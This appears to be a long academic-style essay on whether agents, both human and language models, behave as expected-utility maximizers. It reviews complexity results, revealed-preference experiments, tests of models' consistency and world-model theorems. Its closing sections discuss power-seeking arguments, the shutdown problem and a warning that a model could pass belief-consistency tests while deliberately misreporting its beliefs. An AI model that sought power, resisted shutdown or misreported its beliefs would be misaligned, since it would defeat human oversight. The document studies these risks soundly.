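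An agent that considers each decision in isolation takes B all 98 times, because B has a 2% chance of winning and G has a 1% chance. It then has a 2% chance of winning 98 times and a 98% chance of winning nothing, so its average payoff is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20.

A *greedy* agent makes the decisions in order, taking account of its earlier picks but acting as if each decision were the last. Its first B is worth 0.02 and its first G would be worth 0.01, so it starts with B. A second B would win only when the first one did, so it would add 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. A G would add 0.01, because it wins on a segment where the agent has no win yet. So the agent takes G, and for the same reason it takes G in the other 96 decisions. It wins exactly once on 99 of the 100 segments, for an average payoff of 0.99.

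That is the best possible payoff here, and the agent found it without comparing the 2⁹⁸ combinations. Deciding in isolation earned about a fifth as much. In the same construction with 9,998 decisions and 10,000 segments, deciding in isolation earns 0.02 and the greedy agent earns 0.9999.

Linking a few decisions together doesn't solve the problem. If the links are sparse enough for the agent to be tractable, we can always find a large set of decisions that it treats separately. We then build the wheel from those decisions and give the agent no choice in the rest. The problem also remains if the agent's revealed utility function ranks a win below a loss, because we can then offer the agent a B that never wins, and it will choose B.

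Camara's general theorem applies to many objective functions in which each extra win adds less than the one before, including the square root. If NP ⊄ P/poly, no consistent and tractable way of choosing guarantees any fixed share of the best payoff as the number of decisions grows. The greedy method is tractable and guarantees at least half. (One step of Camara's proof cites his result about the Hadwiger number that relied on the stronger hypothesis, but the weaker result is enough, though the guaranteed share may shrink more slowly.)

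The greedy method can fall to about half the best possible result because it doesn't look ahead. Suppose an agent only needs one win. In its first decision it can cover segments 1–50 or segments 51–99, and in its second the only option covers segments 1–50. The greedy agent picks the first 50 segments and then has to cover them again, so it wins half the time. If it had picked the other 49 first, it would have won 99% of the time.

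The theorem shows that an agent under pressure to do well by its objective function may have to stop satisfying the axioms, because every consistent way of choosing that it could carry out would do worse. According to the coherence argument, the same pressure should lead the agent to satisfy them.

The 2021 draft is still a working paper. According to Camara's website, the *Journal of Political Economy* has asked him to revise and resubmit it.

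### How much the worst case matters

A guarantee concerns the worst menu an agent could face. If the gambles in an agent's environment are mostly unrelated, it may lose little by deciding on each one separately, and it might never encounter anything like the wheel.

Camara has a partial answer. An agent can work out both the isolated choice and the greedy choice, then take whichever has the higher expected payoff. This is still tractable, never does worse than isolation, and does much better on some menus. So we can consider the combined method an improvement even if we don't especially care about worst cases.

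He also argues that the focus on worst cases comes from the axioms, not from the theory of computation. Suppose an investor has a method that finds the best portfolio within a minute for 99% of menus and takes a year for the rest. She could give up after a minute and buy something reasonable. This policy is sensible and tractable, but it isn't consistent in the axioms' sense, which requires the best choice under one utility function every time.

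That is a fair reply to someone who wants to defend the axioms, but it also limits what we can infer about behavior from Camara's theorems. If we assumed that this investor maximizes expected utility, we would predict her choices correctly 99% of the time. Although she isn't a maximizer, that might not matter to an economist who only wants to predict her purchases. The theorems also don't establish how many decisions an agent must face before maximizing becomes too hard to compute, and agents can always compare a few options directly. The theorems therefore give us more reason to doubt that a maximizing model will fit an agent in every situation than to doubt that it fits in the situations the agent usually meets.

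### A ranking for the greedy agent

Another way to rescue the as-if view is to describe the greedy agent's choices with a *lexicographic* ranking, which orders plans as a dictionary orders words. We compare two plans by what their first decisions would be worth alone. If they tie, we compare what their first two decisions would be worth together, and so on. Apart from some complications with ties, the greedy agent picks the highest-ranked plan. Such a ranking can be complete and transitive and satisfy independence. It violates only continuity, because no improvement in a later decision, however large, can make up for a slightly worse first one.

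Camara acknowledges this and replies that his theorem doesn't depend on dropping continuity alone. The agent that compares the isolated and greedy choices does at least as well as either, and no fixed ranking explains its choices, because the function it appears to maximize changes from menu to menu. He also describes a partly random method. When an agent needs only one win, this method guarantees 1 − 1/*e* of the best payoff, or about 63%, which is more than the greedy method guarantees. But an agent using it may choose differently from the same menu the next time.

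These examples show that good tractable methods needn't fit a lexicographic ranking. But an agent can still guarantee itself half by giving up only continuity, as the greedy method does. Someone who never thought rationality required continuity can therefore accept the theorem without concern.

The lexicographic ranking is a poor guide to the greedy agent's objective, though. In the wheel example, it puts every plan that starts with B above every plan that starts with G. It therefore ranks B in all 98 decisions, worth 0.20, above G in all 98, worth 0.98. If the agent takes the decisions in reverse order, the last decision, now taken first, gets the B. The revealed ranking changes even though the agent's objective and rule stay the same, as happened when the employer reversed her interviews.

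### Counting the cost of thinking

The strongest reply for the as-if view is that we should subtract the time and effort of deciding from the agent's payoff. An agent that spent a year finding the perfect portfolio would be foolish. With that subtraction, a heuristic may be the best option after all.

In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave this idea a precise form, *bounded optimality*. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed a similar approach to human thinking, *resource rationality*. On their account, people use heuristics that best balance the quality of their decisions against the mental work required.

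The employer who takes the first candidate scoring at least 80 might be an example. Suppose candidates' scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and she would give up at most 2 points of quality to avoid another interview. If the best person so far scored 80, the next candidate has a 20% chance of being better, by 10 points on average. The expected gain from another interview is then 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, just enough to make it worth holding. The gain is larger if the best score so far is below 80 and smaller if it is above, so her rule is the best possible policy, at least until she runs out of candidates.

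This account makes predictions that her rule alone doesn't. If interviews cost 8 points each instead of 2, she should lower her standard to 60, because a 40% chance of gaining 20 points is worth 8. If they cost half a point, she should raise it to 90. With the original four candidates in alphabetical order, she would hire Adams at the higher cost and Clark at the lower one. No single ranking of the candidates fits both hires from the same shortlist, but she is maximizing the same function of quality and cost each time. The account also predicts that if nobody meets her standard and the earlier candidates are still available, she will hire the best candidate instead of the last.

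To test these predictions, we have to measure the cost of an interview separately. Otherwise we could explain an employer who held out for 95 by assuming that each interview cost an eighth of a point. A resource-rational model with freely chosen costs supports at most the weak as-if claim, but it could support the stable claim if the costs were measured.

Some evidence goes against the simplest version of the theory. An agent that budgets its thinking well might decide beforehand how much effort a problem deserves. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reports that people's effort seems to track how hard a problem is, but they don't appear to allocate it in advance. A defender could reply that judging difficulty in advance itself takes effort, so it is better to start and see. That may be true, but we would need to measure that effort too.

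### Which program is best

Camara points out that telling an agent to maximize expected utility within a time limit is ambiguous, because the agent can always do better on one menu by memorizing the answer, but this makes its program slower on others. To resolve the ambiguity, we have to decide which menus matter most.

Russell and Subramanian's definition settles this by averaging performance over the environment. Suppose one menu in a hundred is like the wheel with 98 decisions, and on the rest the greedy method and isolation earn the same. The greedy method earns about 0.79 more on that menu, or 0.0079 more per menu on average. If its extra calculation reduces the payoff by 0.005 per menu, the greedy program is better. If the reduction is 0.01, isolation is better, and an agent that loses four-fifths of the available payoff on the wheel may still have the best program for its environment.

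In both cases "optimal" describes the program, and an optimal program doesn't guarantee that the agent's individual choices are consistent. The greedy program can be bounded-optimal even though its choices violate continuity. To predict what a bounded-optimal agent will do, we need to know its objective function, its environment and what its machine can compute. We can't replace these with a utility function over outcomes and assume that the agent always picks the best outcome.

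### Deciding how to decide

The oldest objection to counting the time and effort of thinking is that it leads to a regress. To find the right standard, the employer has to know how candidates' scores vary and then compare the gain from another interview with its cost. That also takes time. If she tries to work out how much time to spend on it, she has to spend time on that question too, and so on forever. In 1964, Winter made a similar objection to theories of the firm: a firm trying to gather the right amount of information would need more information to know what that amount was.

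One answer is that the later steps soon stop being worthwhile. If candidates are plentiful and each interview costs 2 points, the employer averages 80 points after costs with a standard of 80, 79.5 with a standard of 75, and about 79.2 with a standard of 85. Either mistake loses her less than the cost of one interview, so she has little reason to calculate the standard exactly, and even less to work out how carefully to calculate it.

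This works only if she starts with a reasonable guess. With a standard of 98, she would on average need 50 interviews and finish one point below zero. She needs experience or advice to know that her guess is reasonable, and at some point she has to rely on that experience or advice without having worked out whether she should.

The economist Barton Lipman offered a more formal answer in 1991. He showed that, under certain conditions, we can represent the whole series of decisions about how to decide as a single choice. This representation makes the theory coherent, but it doesn't give the employer a way to find the right standard with little effort.

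A defender of the as-if view can also say that the agent never has to solve the problem. Evolution, training or a designer may have given it a good rule, and bounded optimality requires only that no other program would do better. This avoids the regress because the agent need not have chosen its rule by calculation. But we then need another reason to think the rule is the best available. A designer may find searching all possible programs as hard as the agent would, and selection produces the best rule only if that rule is among the candidates and the environment stays stable for long enough.

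It also matters whether the employer adjusts her standard when costs change. Suppose she inherited the standard of 80 from a predecessor, who faced a cost of 2 points per interview, and each interview now costs 8. If she worked out the standard for herself, she would lower it to 60 and earn an average of 60 points after costs. If she kept it at 80 because it had always worked, she would average 50.

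## Measured consistency and success in people and language models

If avoiding losses pushes agents toward consistency, people who do well should be more consistent on average than people who do badly. Economists can test this by giving people a series of budgets, scoring how closely a single utility function fits each person's choices, and comparing the score with that person's wealth.

### Scoring consistency

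Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, asked 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel to divide points between a blue account and a red one. Each person did this 25 times, at varying exchange rates. Each time, the computer picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted toward the person's earnings.

Suppose in one round a woman can have 100 blue points, 50 red points or any mixture in between, giving up two blue points for each red one. She takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the rate is reversed, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. In the first round she could have had 50 blue and 25 red, which is more of both colors than she took in the second. So if she likes having more points, her first choice shows that she prefers 20 blue and 40 red to 40 blue and 20 red. By the same reasoning, her second choice shows the opposite preference.

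These choices violate the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. A person violates GARP if she picks one option when another would have cost less, even though her other choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she prefers the cheaper one. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function fits all her choices if and only if they satisfy GARP. The theorem also applies to shopping receipts.

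Most people violate GARP at least once in experiments like this, so economists also measure how bad the violations are. The *efficiency index* is the largest share of every budget that we can keep while removing all violations. In the example, each choice would have cost 80% of the budget in the other round. If we cut both budgets by 20%, neither choice counts as better than the other, so the woman's index is 0.8. The shopper who always bought the more expensive fruit has an index of 0.5, because each week she could have bought the other week's basket for half the money.

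A good score means little if random choices would probably earn one too. With just the two budgets above, the woman violates GARP only if each of her choices falls on the third of the line that lies inside the other budget. If she picked points at random, this would happen one time in nine, and she would pass the test otherwise. A test has more *power* if random choosers are more likely to fail it. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people choosing at random from 25 budgets each. All of them violated GARP, and their average index was 0.66.

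The Dutch participants averaged 0.88. About 23% had no violations, and 45% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for close enough to consistent. *GARP-EFM* (2026) analyzes another dataset, in which only 20 of 154 consumers satisfied GARP across 50 budgets. So the outcome as-if claim is strictly false for most people in these experiments, though their choices are much closer to maximizing than to random.

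That may be close enough for prediction. *GARP-EFM* also describes training a forecasting model on artificial records of perfect maximizers, and Andrews reports that this kind of training substantially improved predictions of consumers' choices.

A high score doesn't show that someone chose well. A person who puts everything in the blue account every time has a perfect index of 1, even though both accounts are equally likely to pay and the red one would often have given her more points. Choi and colleagues found 29 people who almost always did something like this. To catch such cases, they added a mirror image of each choice, with the colors and prices swapped, and recalculated the index. Someone who cares only about points should still be consistent, but the average index fell to 0.73.

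They also note that people may satisfy GARP because they follow a simple rule to cope with a hard problem. The ranking that fits their choices may then differ from their true preferences, as with the employer's hiring rule.

### Whether consistent people are richer

Berg and Gigerenzer complained in 2010 that behavioral economists had produced almost no evidence that people who violate the axioms earn less, are less happy or die sooner. Choi and colleagues soon supplied some evidence about money. They studied 517 households in which the person who handled the finances was at least 35 and had taken part in the experiment. When that person's consistency index was one standard deviation higher, the household had about 18% more wealth, excluding pensions, than households with similar incomes, education, jobs and families. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a difference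 of about 3% to 33%. When the sample included younger people, the estimate was 15%.

The association hardly changed when Choi and colleagues controlled for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live. It shrank somewhat when they added scores on a short test of trick questions, such as what a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. More consistent people were also more likely to own their homes, which Dutch tax law strongly encourages.

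Still, nobody assigned people to be consistent or inconsistent, so the study can't show that consistency makes people richer. Managing more money might give someone practice at this kind of problem. Or people who think carefully might both score well and save more, in which case teaching them to satisfy GARP wouldn't increase their savings. Choi and colleagues favor this second kind of explanation and treat the index as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions.

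Even if they are right, this doesn't establish the stable as-if claim. A person could be consistent about colored points and about mortgages without having one utility function that predicts both.

### Whether inconsistency pays

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 881 people in Canada to make 40 choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and 32 choices involving risk. They then totaled the expected value of each person's 72 choices, discounting delayed payments by 5% a year. The people they classified as violating expected utility theory had totals $112 higher than everyone else's, or $56 higher after Berg and colleagues adjusted for the extra risk those people took. People whose willingness to wait changed with the starting date had totals $213 higher. The highest and lowest totals differed by $1,159.

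People did not actually receive these totals. The totals also come from the same choices that Berg and colleagues used to measure inconsistency, which makes the result less surprising. Suppose someone always takes $65 now over $195 a year later. She is perfectly consistent, but gives up about $120 in present value each time. If she waits for the $195 in only one version of the question, her total rises by about $120 and she becomes inconsistent. If she waited every time, she would be consistent and her total would be higher still.

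Berg and colleagues say that consistent people did worse because most of them were consistently impatient or consistently averse to risk. So the experiment mainly shows that being consistent doesn't help if you consistently give up money, not that changing your mind is profitable in itself. But this doesn't fully explain why the people they classified as violating expected utility theory also had totals $93 higher on the questions about waiting, which involved no risk.

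Their method of identifying violators also has a problem. They counted most people who took $60 for certain over an even chance of $120 or nothing but turned down the certain $60 for an even chance of $80 or $40, and most people who did the reverse. These people make up 422 of their 553 violators, but expected utility theory allows both patterns. Suppose $0, $40, $60, $80 and $120 have utilities of 0, 50, 60, 75 and 80. Then the certain $60 has a utility of 60, while the first gamble has an expected utility of 40 and the second 62.5, so the first pattern maximizes expected utility. These people instead violate the extra assumption that a person is either averse to every risk or drawn to every risk.

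Some of the other violations are clearer. For instance, 79 people preferred a gamble to a sure amount but turned down a gamble with the same prizes and better odds.

The two studies are compatible because someone can satisfy GARP while violating the independence axiom of expected utility. The studies also judge success differently. Household wealth is at least measured outside the experiment, whereas Berg and colleagues' totals assume that everyone should be indifferent to risk and discount the future by 5% a year, so an impatient person could have a low total even if she chose exactly what she wanted.

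### Deciding in isolation

People can also be consistent within each decision and still lose money because they don't consider their decisions together. In a 1981 problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices at once. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better at the same odds. When people saw the combined gambles, all of them picked the better one.

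This shows that people often fail to combine their choices, but not what they do instead. Ellis and Freeman designed experiments to find out. In one, a person buys imaginary apples and oranges with two separate budgets, and the experimenters pay her according to her total of each fruit. The payment in dollars is two-fifths of (√apples + √oranges)², which she can look up in a table.

In one round, she has 8 tokens to spend where apples cost 2 and oranges cost 1, and 24 tokens to spend where both cost 2. If she brackets narrowly, treating each budget as the only one, she buys 1 apple and 6 oranges with the first and 6 of each with the second. That makes 7 apples and 12 oranges, worth $14.93. This strategy is dominated, because she could have had 8 apples and 12 oranges by buying 8 oranges with the first budget, and 8 apples and 4 oranges with the second. The best she can do is 10 of each, worth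 $16. To find this, she has to bracket broadly, which means considering both budgets at once.

About 100 students took part in each of three experiments. Allowing for two small mistakes, 40% fitted narrow bracketing in the shopping experiment and 15% fitted broad bracketing. When students divided money between risky assets, 43% fitted narrow bracketing and nobody fitted broad bracketing. When they divided money between two strangers, 43% fitted narrow bracketing and 10% fitted broad. Someone choosing at random would have had less than one chance in 100,000 of passing either test in the last two experiments. About half of the students fitted neither pattern, though a less strict method classified 73% of all students as closest to narrow bracketing and 14% as closest to broad.

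The outcome as-if claim can be true or false of a narrow bracketer, depending on which outcomes we specify. A utility function over what she chooses from each separate budget fits her choices, but one over her combined totals doesn't. Her choices also depend on how someone else divides up the problem, so a function fitted to her totals may fail if the same options are divided differently. Broad bracketing was more common in the shopping experiment than in the other two, and Ellis and Freeman suggest that some people bracket differently in different situations.

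Camara's theorems could excuse narrow bracketing when combining many decisions is too hard for any agent, but people also do it when combining the decisions is easy. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) paid online workers to decode strings of letters. They offered some workers a choice between decoding 15 strings for $6 and decoding 30 for a higher total. They told other workers that 15 strings were required, and asked how much extra they would want for 15 more.

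The two groups faced the same choice, but in one version of the experiment, the first group wanted an average of $2.88 for the additional work and the second group wanted only $2.07. The second group seems to have mostly ignored the strings they already had to do, since people with no required strings wanted about the same amount, $2.31.

The second group only had to add 15 to 15 and $2 to the payment on offer. Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that narrow bracketing was a mistake, not a sensible way for the workers to save mental effort. A defender of resource rationality could reply that the workers still had to notice that the total mattered, and that people who habitually look only at the choice in front of them wouldn't notice. That habit may explain the mistake, but an observer would need to know about the habit to predict the mistake.

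### Language models with budgets

Researchers can put thousands of choices to a language model and start a new conversation each time, so the model has no access to its earlier answers. In a 2023 study that Andrews reviews, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budgets to divide in problems about risk, waiting, sharing money and buying food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in similar experiments.

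The outcome claim was almost exactly true of GPT-3.5 on those budgets, but each problem had only two goods and there were relatively few budgets. Andrews accepts that the tests were powerful enough for their purpose, but thinks tests with more goods and budgets may reveal more violations.

According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that language models satisfied GARP much less often when told to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert. A model might well have different preferences in different roles and still be consistent in each, so the fall in consistency is a worse problem for the as-if view than a change in preferences would be.

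*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that results of this kind vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. It also questions whether the theory applies to these experiments, which treat a prompt as a budget and the generated text as a purchase, while the theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets.

Newer tests directly examine whether irrelevant details affect choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures utility by the scores a model gives to the labels on a menu, or by the model's choices if its developer keeps those scores private. It tests for completeness, transitivity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and three other properties. In choices between risk and return, several models behaved like textbook rational agents. But the paper sharply distinguishes being coherent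 about the economic content of a choice from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features. For example, a model might always prefer higher returns at the same risk, yet choose differently when someone relabels the options. The outcome claim could then be true of that model for one set of labels even though the stable claim would be false.

### Utility functions fitted to a model's preferences

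Budgets cover only a small part of what a language model might have preferences about. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes described in words, including personal gains for the model and events in the wider world. They modeled each outcome's utility as an average with some random variation, and fitted both to how often a model picked one outcome over another. The fitted utilities matched larger models' choices more closely, and those choices contained fewer cycles. When the options included lotteries, larger models also came closer to maximizing expected utility.

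This is evidence for the outcome claim, since Mazeika and colleagues listed the outcomes in advance. They also reported that the fitted utilities stayed similar when they changed the wording or language of the questions, which gives some support to the stable claim. But the order of the options did affect the answers, so they asked each question in both orders and combined the results. If a model always picks whichever outcome comes first, it picks each one half the time, and the method treats it as indifferent. That may be a fair description of its preferences, but to predict its answer in a particular conversation, we need to know the order rather than the utilities.

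Critics have also objected to forcing the models to choose. A model that can't compare two outcomes must still pick one, so the method can't easily tell a preferential gap from indifference. Researchers could test for gaps by slightly improving one of the two outcomes and checking whether the model then picks it every time.

Another concern is that a model's answers to questions about hypothetical outcomes may not match how it acts when given a task.

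### What models say and what they do

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated beliefs with their actions. They described patients to a model and asked for the probability that each had a certain condition. In separate conversations, they asked it to diagnose the same patients as ill or healthy, or to decline to decide. They then tested whether these decisions could have come from an agent that believed the stated probabilities and chose at least roughly in line with some utility function.

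Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, so its probabilities look well calibrated. It then diagnoses 40 of the patients as ill, of whom 20 are, and 60 as healthy, of whom 10 are ill. The patients it diagnosed as ill were three times as likely to have the disease as the rest, so it must have used information that its 30% estimate left out. No utility function can explain this if the model really believed that all 100 patients had the same chance of disease.

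This test works only if utility depends solely on the diagnosis and whether the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues point out that without this restriction, any behavior would fit some utility function, as with the weak as-if claim. Their test therefore concerns the outcome claim, in a form that allows some randomness in the model's choices.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all of which now have more capable successors. The tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the diagnoses contained information that the stated probabilities lacked, though usually not much for the stronger models. When the researchers predicted who was ill from both the stated probability and the diagnosis, instead of the probability alone, their average error fell by about 5% for GPT-5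 with more reasoning and for DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. The reduction varied a lot between tasks. For DeepSeek, it was 22% for heart disease and zero for diabetes.

A second test examined whether the models' diagnoses shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The shift was clear in nine of the 16 combinations and too weak to be sure of in six. In the remaining combination, Llama on fever, the model failed the test outright.

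Yamin and colleagues also reworded the question, telling the model that they would score its probabilities by a rule that rewards honest answers. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's probabilities about as much as repeating the original question did, but it changed Llama's much more. So the stronger models passed one small test of stability, though it involved the same patients and a similar question.

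Passing all these tests would have shown only that a model's behavior was indistinguishable from that of some agent that believed what it said. Yamin and colleagues warn that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

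## What broad competence implies for heuristic agents

Language models do well at a wide range of tasks even though they fail strict tests of consistency. Perhaps broad success requires something other than consistent preferences. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that broad success requires knowledge of how the environment works.

The agent in this setting receives its goals from someone else, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals the agent has to complete in sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot has to either fix a machine or find an engineer. The *failure rate*, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25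 reaches it at least 60% of the time.

The environment has finitely many states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Actions can have uncertain results, but the probabilities of those results never change. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent satisfies the expected utility axioms or that it works in any particular way.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

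Suppose a robot's environment includes a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. We tell the robot to press a red or a blue button and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most *r* times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than *r* times.

Blue is the better bet when *r* is 0, and red is better when *r* is 9. A perfect agent switches to red when *r* reaches 3, because the chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. So we can tell from where it switches that the door opens about three times in ten, even if we have never seen anyone push it.

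Our estimate is rougher for an agent with a failure rate of 0.5. The agent has to press blue when *r* is 1 and red when *r* is 4, but it could press either button for values in between, so the estimate could be off by about 0.1.

The theorem generalizes this method. If *P* is the true probability that an action has a certain result, we can estimate it with an error of at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/[(*n* − 1)(1 − δ)]), where *n* is the greatest depth at which the agent's failure rate is at most δ. For the door, this maximum error is 0.065 for a perfect agent at depth 101, and 0.092 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 at the same depth. It is also 0.065 for an agent at depth 10,001 that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate. So even an agent that usually fails must know a lot about its environment if it has some success at very long tasks.

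The agent may still know little about rare events. For an outcome that happens one time in a thousand, the error limit for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the outcome's probability.

The result also doesn't apply to agents that only look one step ahead. To have the best chance of opening the door right now, a robot only needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, not how often pushing works. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it is perfect at its short-term goals.

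Real agents do well at some goals and fail completely at others, so the theorem may guarantee nothing about them. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the researchers' method still recovered the probabilities fairly accurately when the agent did well on average.

Others have relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize and observe only part of their environment, and shows that acting randomly doesn't remove an agent's need to learn about its environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) derives similar results from average performance, but notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its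 goals never test.

Richens and colleagues' result also applies to heuristic agents. It shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses a model to plan. A large collection of rules of thumb would be enough, as long as the rules together reflect the facts. An outfielder who watches the angle of the ball can catch it without knowing where it will land, but that rule won't help her if we ask her to let the ball bounce twice and then throw it to second base.

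Still, having a world model does not imply having a utility function. A taxi driver who can reach any address in Berkeley must know the streets, but we can't tell from this where she goes on her day off. The agent's goals in the theorem are like the addresses her passengers give her. For each goal, the agent acts roughly as if it maximized the chance of reaching that goal, but it may not rank the goals themselves.

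We also can't work out both what an agent wants and what it believes from what it does. As Levine notes, the same behavior fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. Someone who walks to a closed café may want coffee and think the café is open, or may know it is closed and want a walk.

### Predicting the agent somewhere new

Even if we know an agent's utility function, we may not be able to predict its behavior in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI uses its own model of the world to maximize a utility we can measure, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its original environment.

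In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The first cures 40% of patients and the second cures 60%, so the AI picks the second. Then all the patients start taking another drug, which gives them all the blood pressure that only two in five had before.

Among those two in five, the first treatment cured half and the second cured everyone. Nobody has seen how either treatment affects the other patients at their new blood pressure. The first treatment could now cure anywhere from 20% to 80% of all patients, and the second anywhere from 40% to 100%. The AI will stay with the second treatment if it thinks the cure rates are 20% and 80%, but switch to the first if it thinks they are 80% and 40%. Both beliefs fit everything the AI did and saw before the change.

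We can do better when the new environment resembles the old one. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients already had the new blood pressure, and the first treatment cured 50 of those 90 while the second cured 80. In the new environment, the first treatment would then cure between 50% and 60% of all patients and the second between 80% and 90%, so we could be sure that the AI wouldn't pick the first.

Bellot and colleagues extend their results to approximate maximizers, which reliably reject an option only if another is better by more than some margin. In the last case, we know that the second treatment is at least 20 percentage points better. That is enough to predict an AI with a margin of 10 points, but not one with a margin of 30. Prediction also gets harder if the AI's goal is merely correlated with recovery. If we know only that blood pressure will change, not how, we can't rule out any decision,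 however long we have watched the AI.

Even if one utility function keeps fitting an agent perfectly, we can't use it to predict the agent without also knowing what the agent believes about its new circumstances. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use the stable as-if claim.

An agent that succeeds in many different environments is easier to predict, because we can rule out more of the models it might have. Levine explains how Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have learned what causes what if it stays close to the best possible performance under a wide enough range of changes. But this assumes that the agent copes with the changes. Levine gives the example of a thermostat that doesn't, because someone has wired it to an air conditioner instead of a heater and it cools the room whenever the room gets too cold.

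### Power-seeking

Broad competence gives an agent knowledge, but not necessarily a single set of goals. DragonGod suspected that the problems posed for ideal agents don't apply to heuristic ones, but whether they apply to broadly competent heuristic agents remains open. The problems require different things of an agent, so some can apply without the others.

The usual argument is that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so most capable agents will seek it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out how much of this is true for an expected utility maximizer whose utility function we know nothing about. He measures the agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about. If one option leaves open every outcome that another does, plus more, the agent is more likely to choose it. This applies to survival, since an agent that stays switched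 on can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been switched off.

Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so the agent's choice depends on what it wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome prefers the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers the second, because a 25% chance is better than one in nine. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such agents will do.

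He thinks the argument is stronger for agents that could get nearly absolute power, which most maximizers would want unless getting it had serious drawbacks or they expected to do very well without it. But he assumes throughout that the agent maximizes expected utility, and he is skeptical of the coherence arguments for that assumption.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop that assumption. Suppose Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. We can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer dies under two of them and survives under four, because there are more ways to survive. A rule is *retargetable* if, whenever it leads to death, we can change its settings so that it leads to fruit instead. The same kind of counting works for any such rule.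 Many rules that don't maximize anything are retargetable, though a rule that always goes left is not.

This is probably the best argument that the problem returns for heuristic agents, since a useful AI system is one that people can direct to many tasks. But not all heuristics have this tendency. Suppose Pac-Man is a satisficer who always considers the ghost first. If only one of the three outcomes is good enough, he dies in one case out of three. If two are good enough, he dies in two cases out of three.

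The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. A rule that picks one of the three outcomes at random counts as tending to seek power because it survives two-thirds of the time, but it wouldn't make any effort to survive. The worry about AI is that a system will keep working to gain power when people try to stop it, which requires persistently pursuing some goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that even an agent with goals might not seek power just because power would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that an AI would cause a catastrophe because power is useful to it, we need a reason to think that its other values won't restrain it in the same way.

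The problem therefore returns only partly for an agent that merely behaves like a maximizer. If its behavior fits a utility function only in familiar situations, we have little reason to expect it to pursue power in unfamiliar ones. But an agent doesn't have to be perfectly consistent to pursue power, since people often violate the expected utility axioms and some still pursue power for decades.

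### Resistance to shutdown

An agent that resists correction needs some preference about what happens after someone corrects it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can protect a shutdown button, press it or leave it alone. The agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

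The theorem has six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it looks ahead, and that it doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake. They don't include completeness or continuity, so this problem can return for agents that are not expected utility maximizers.

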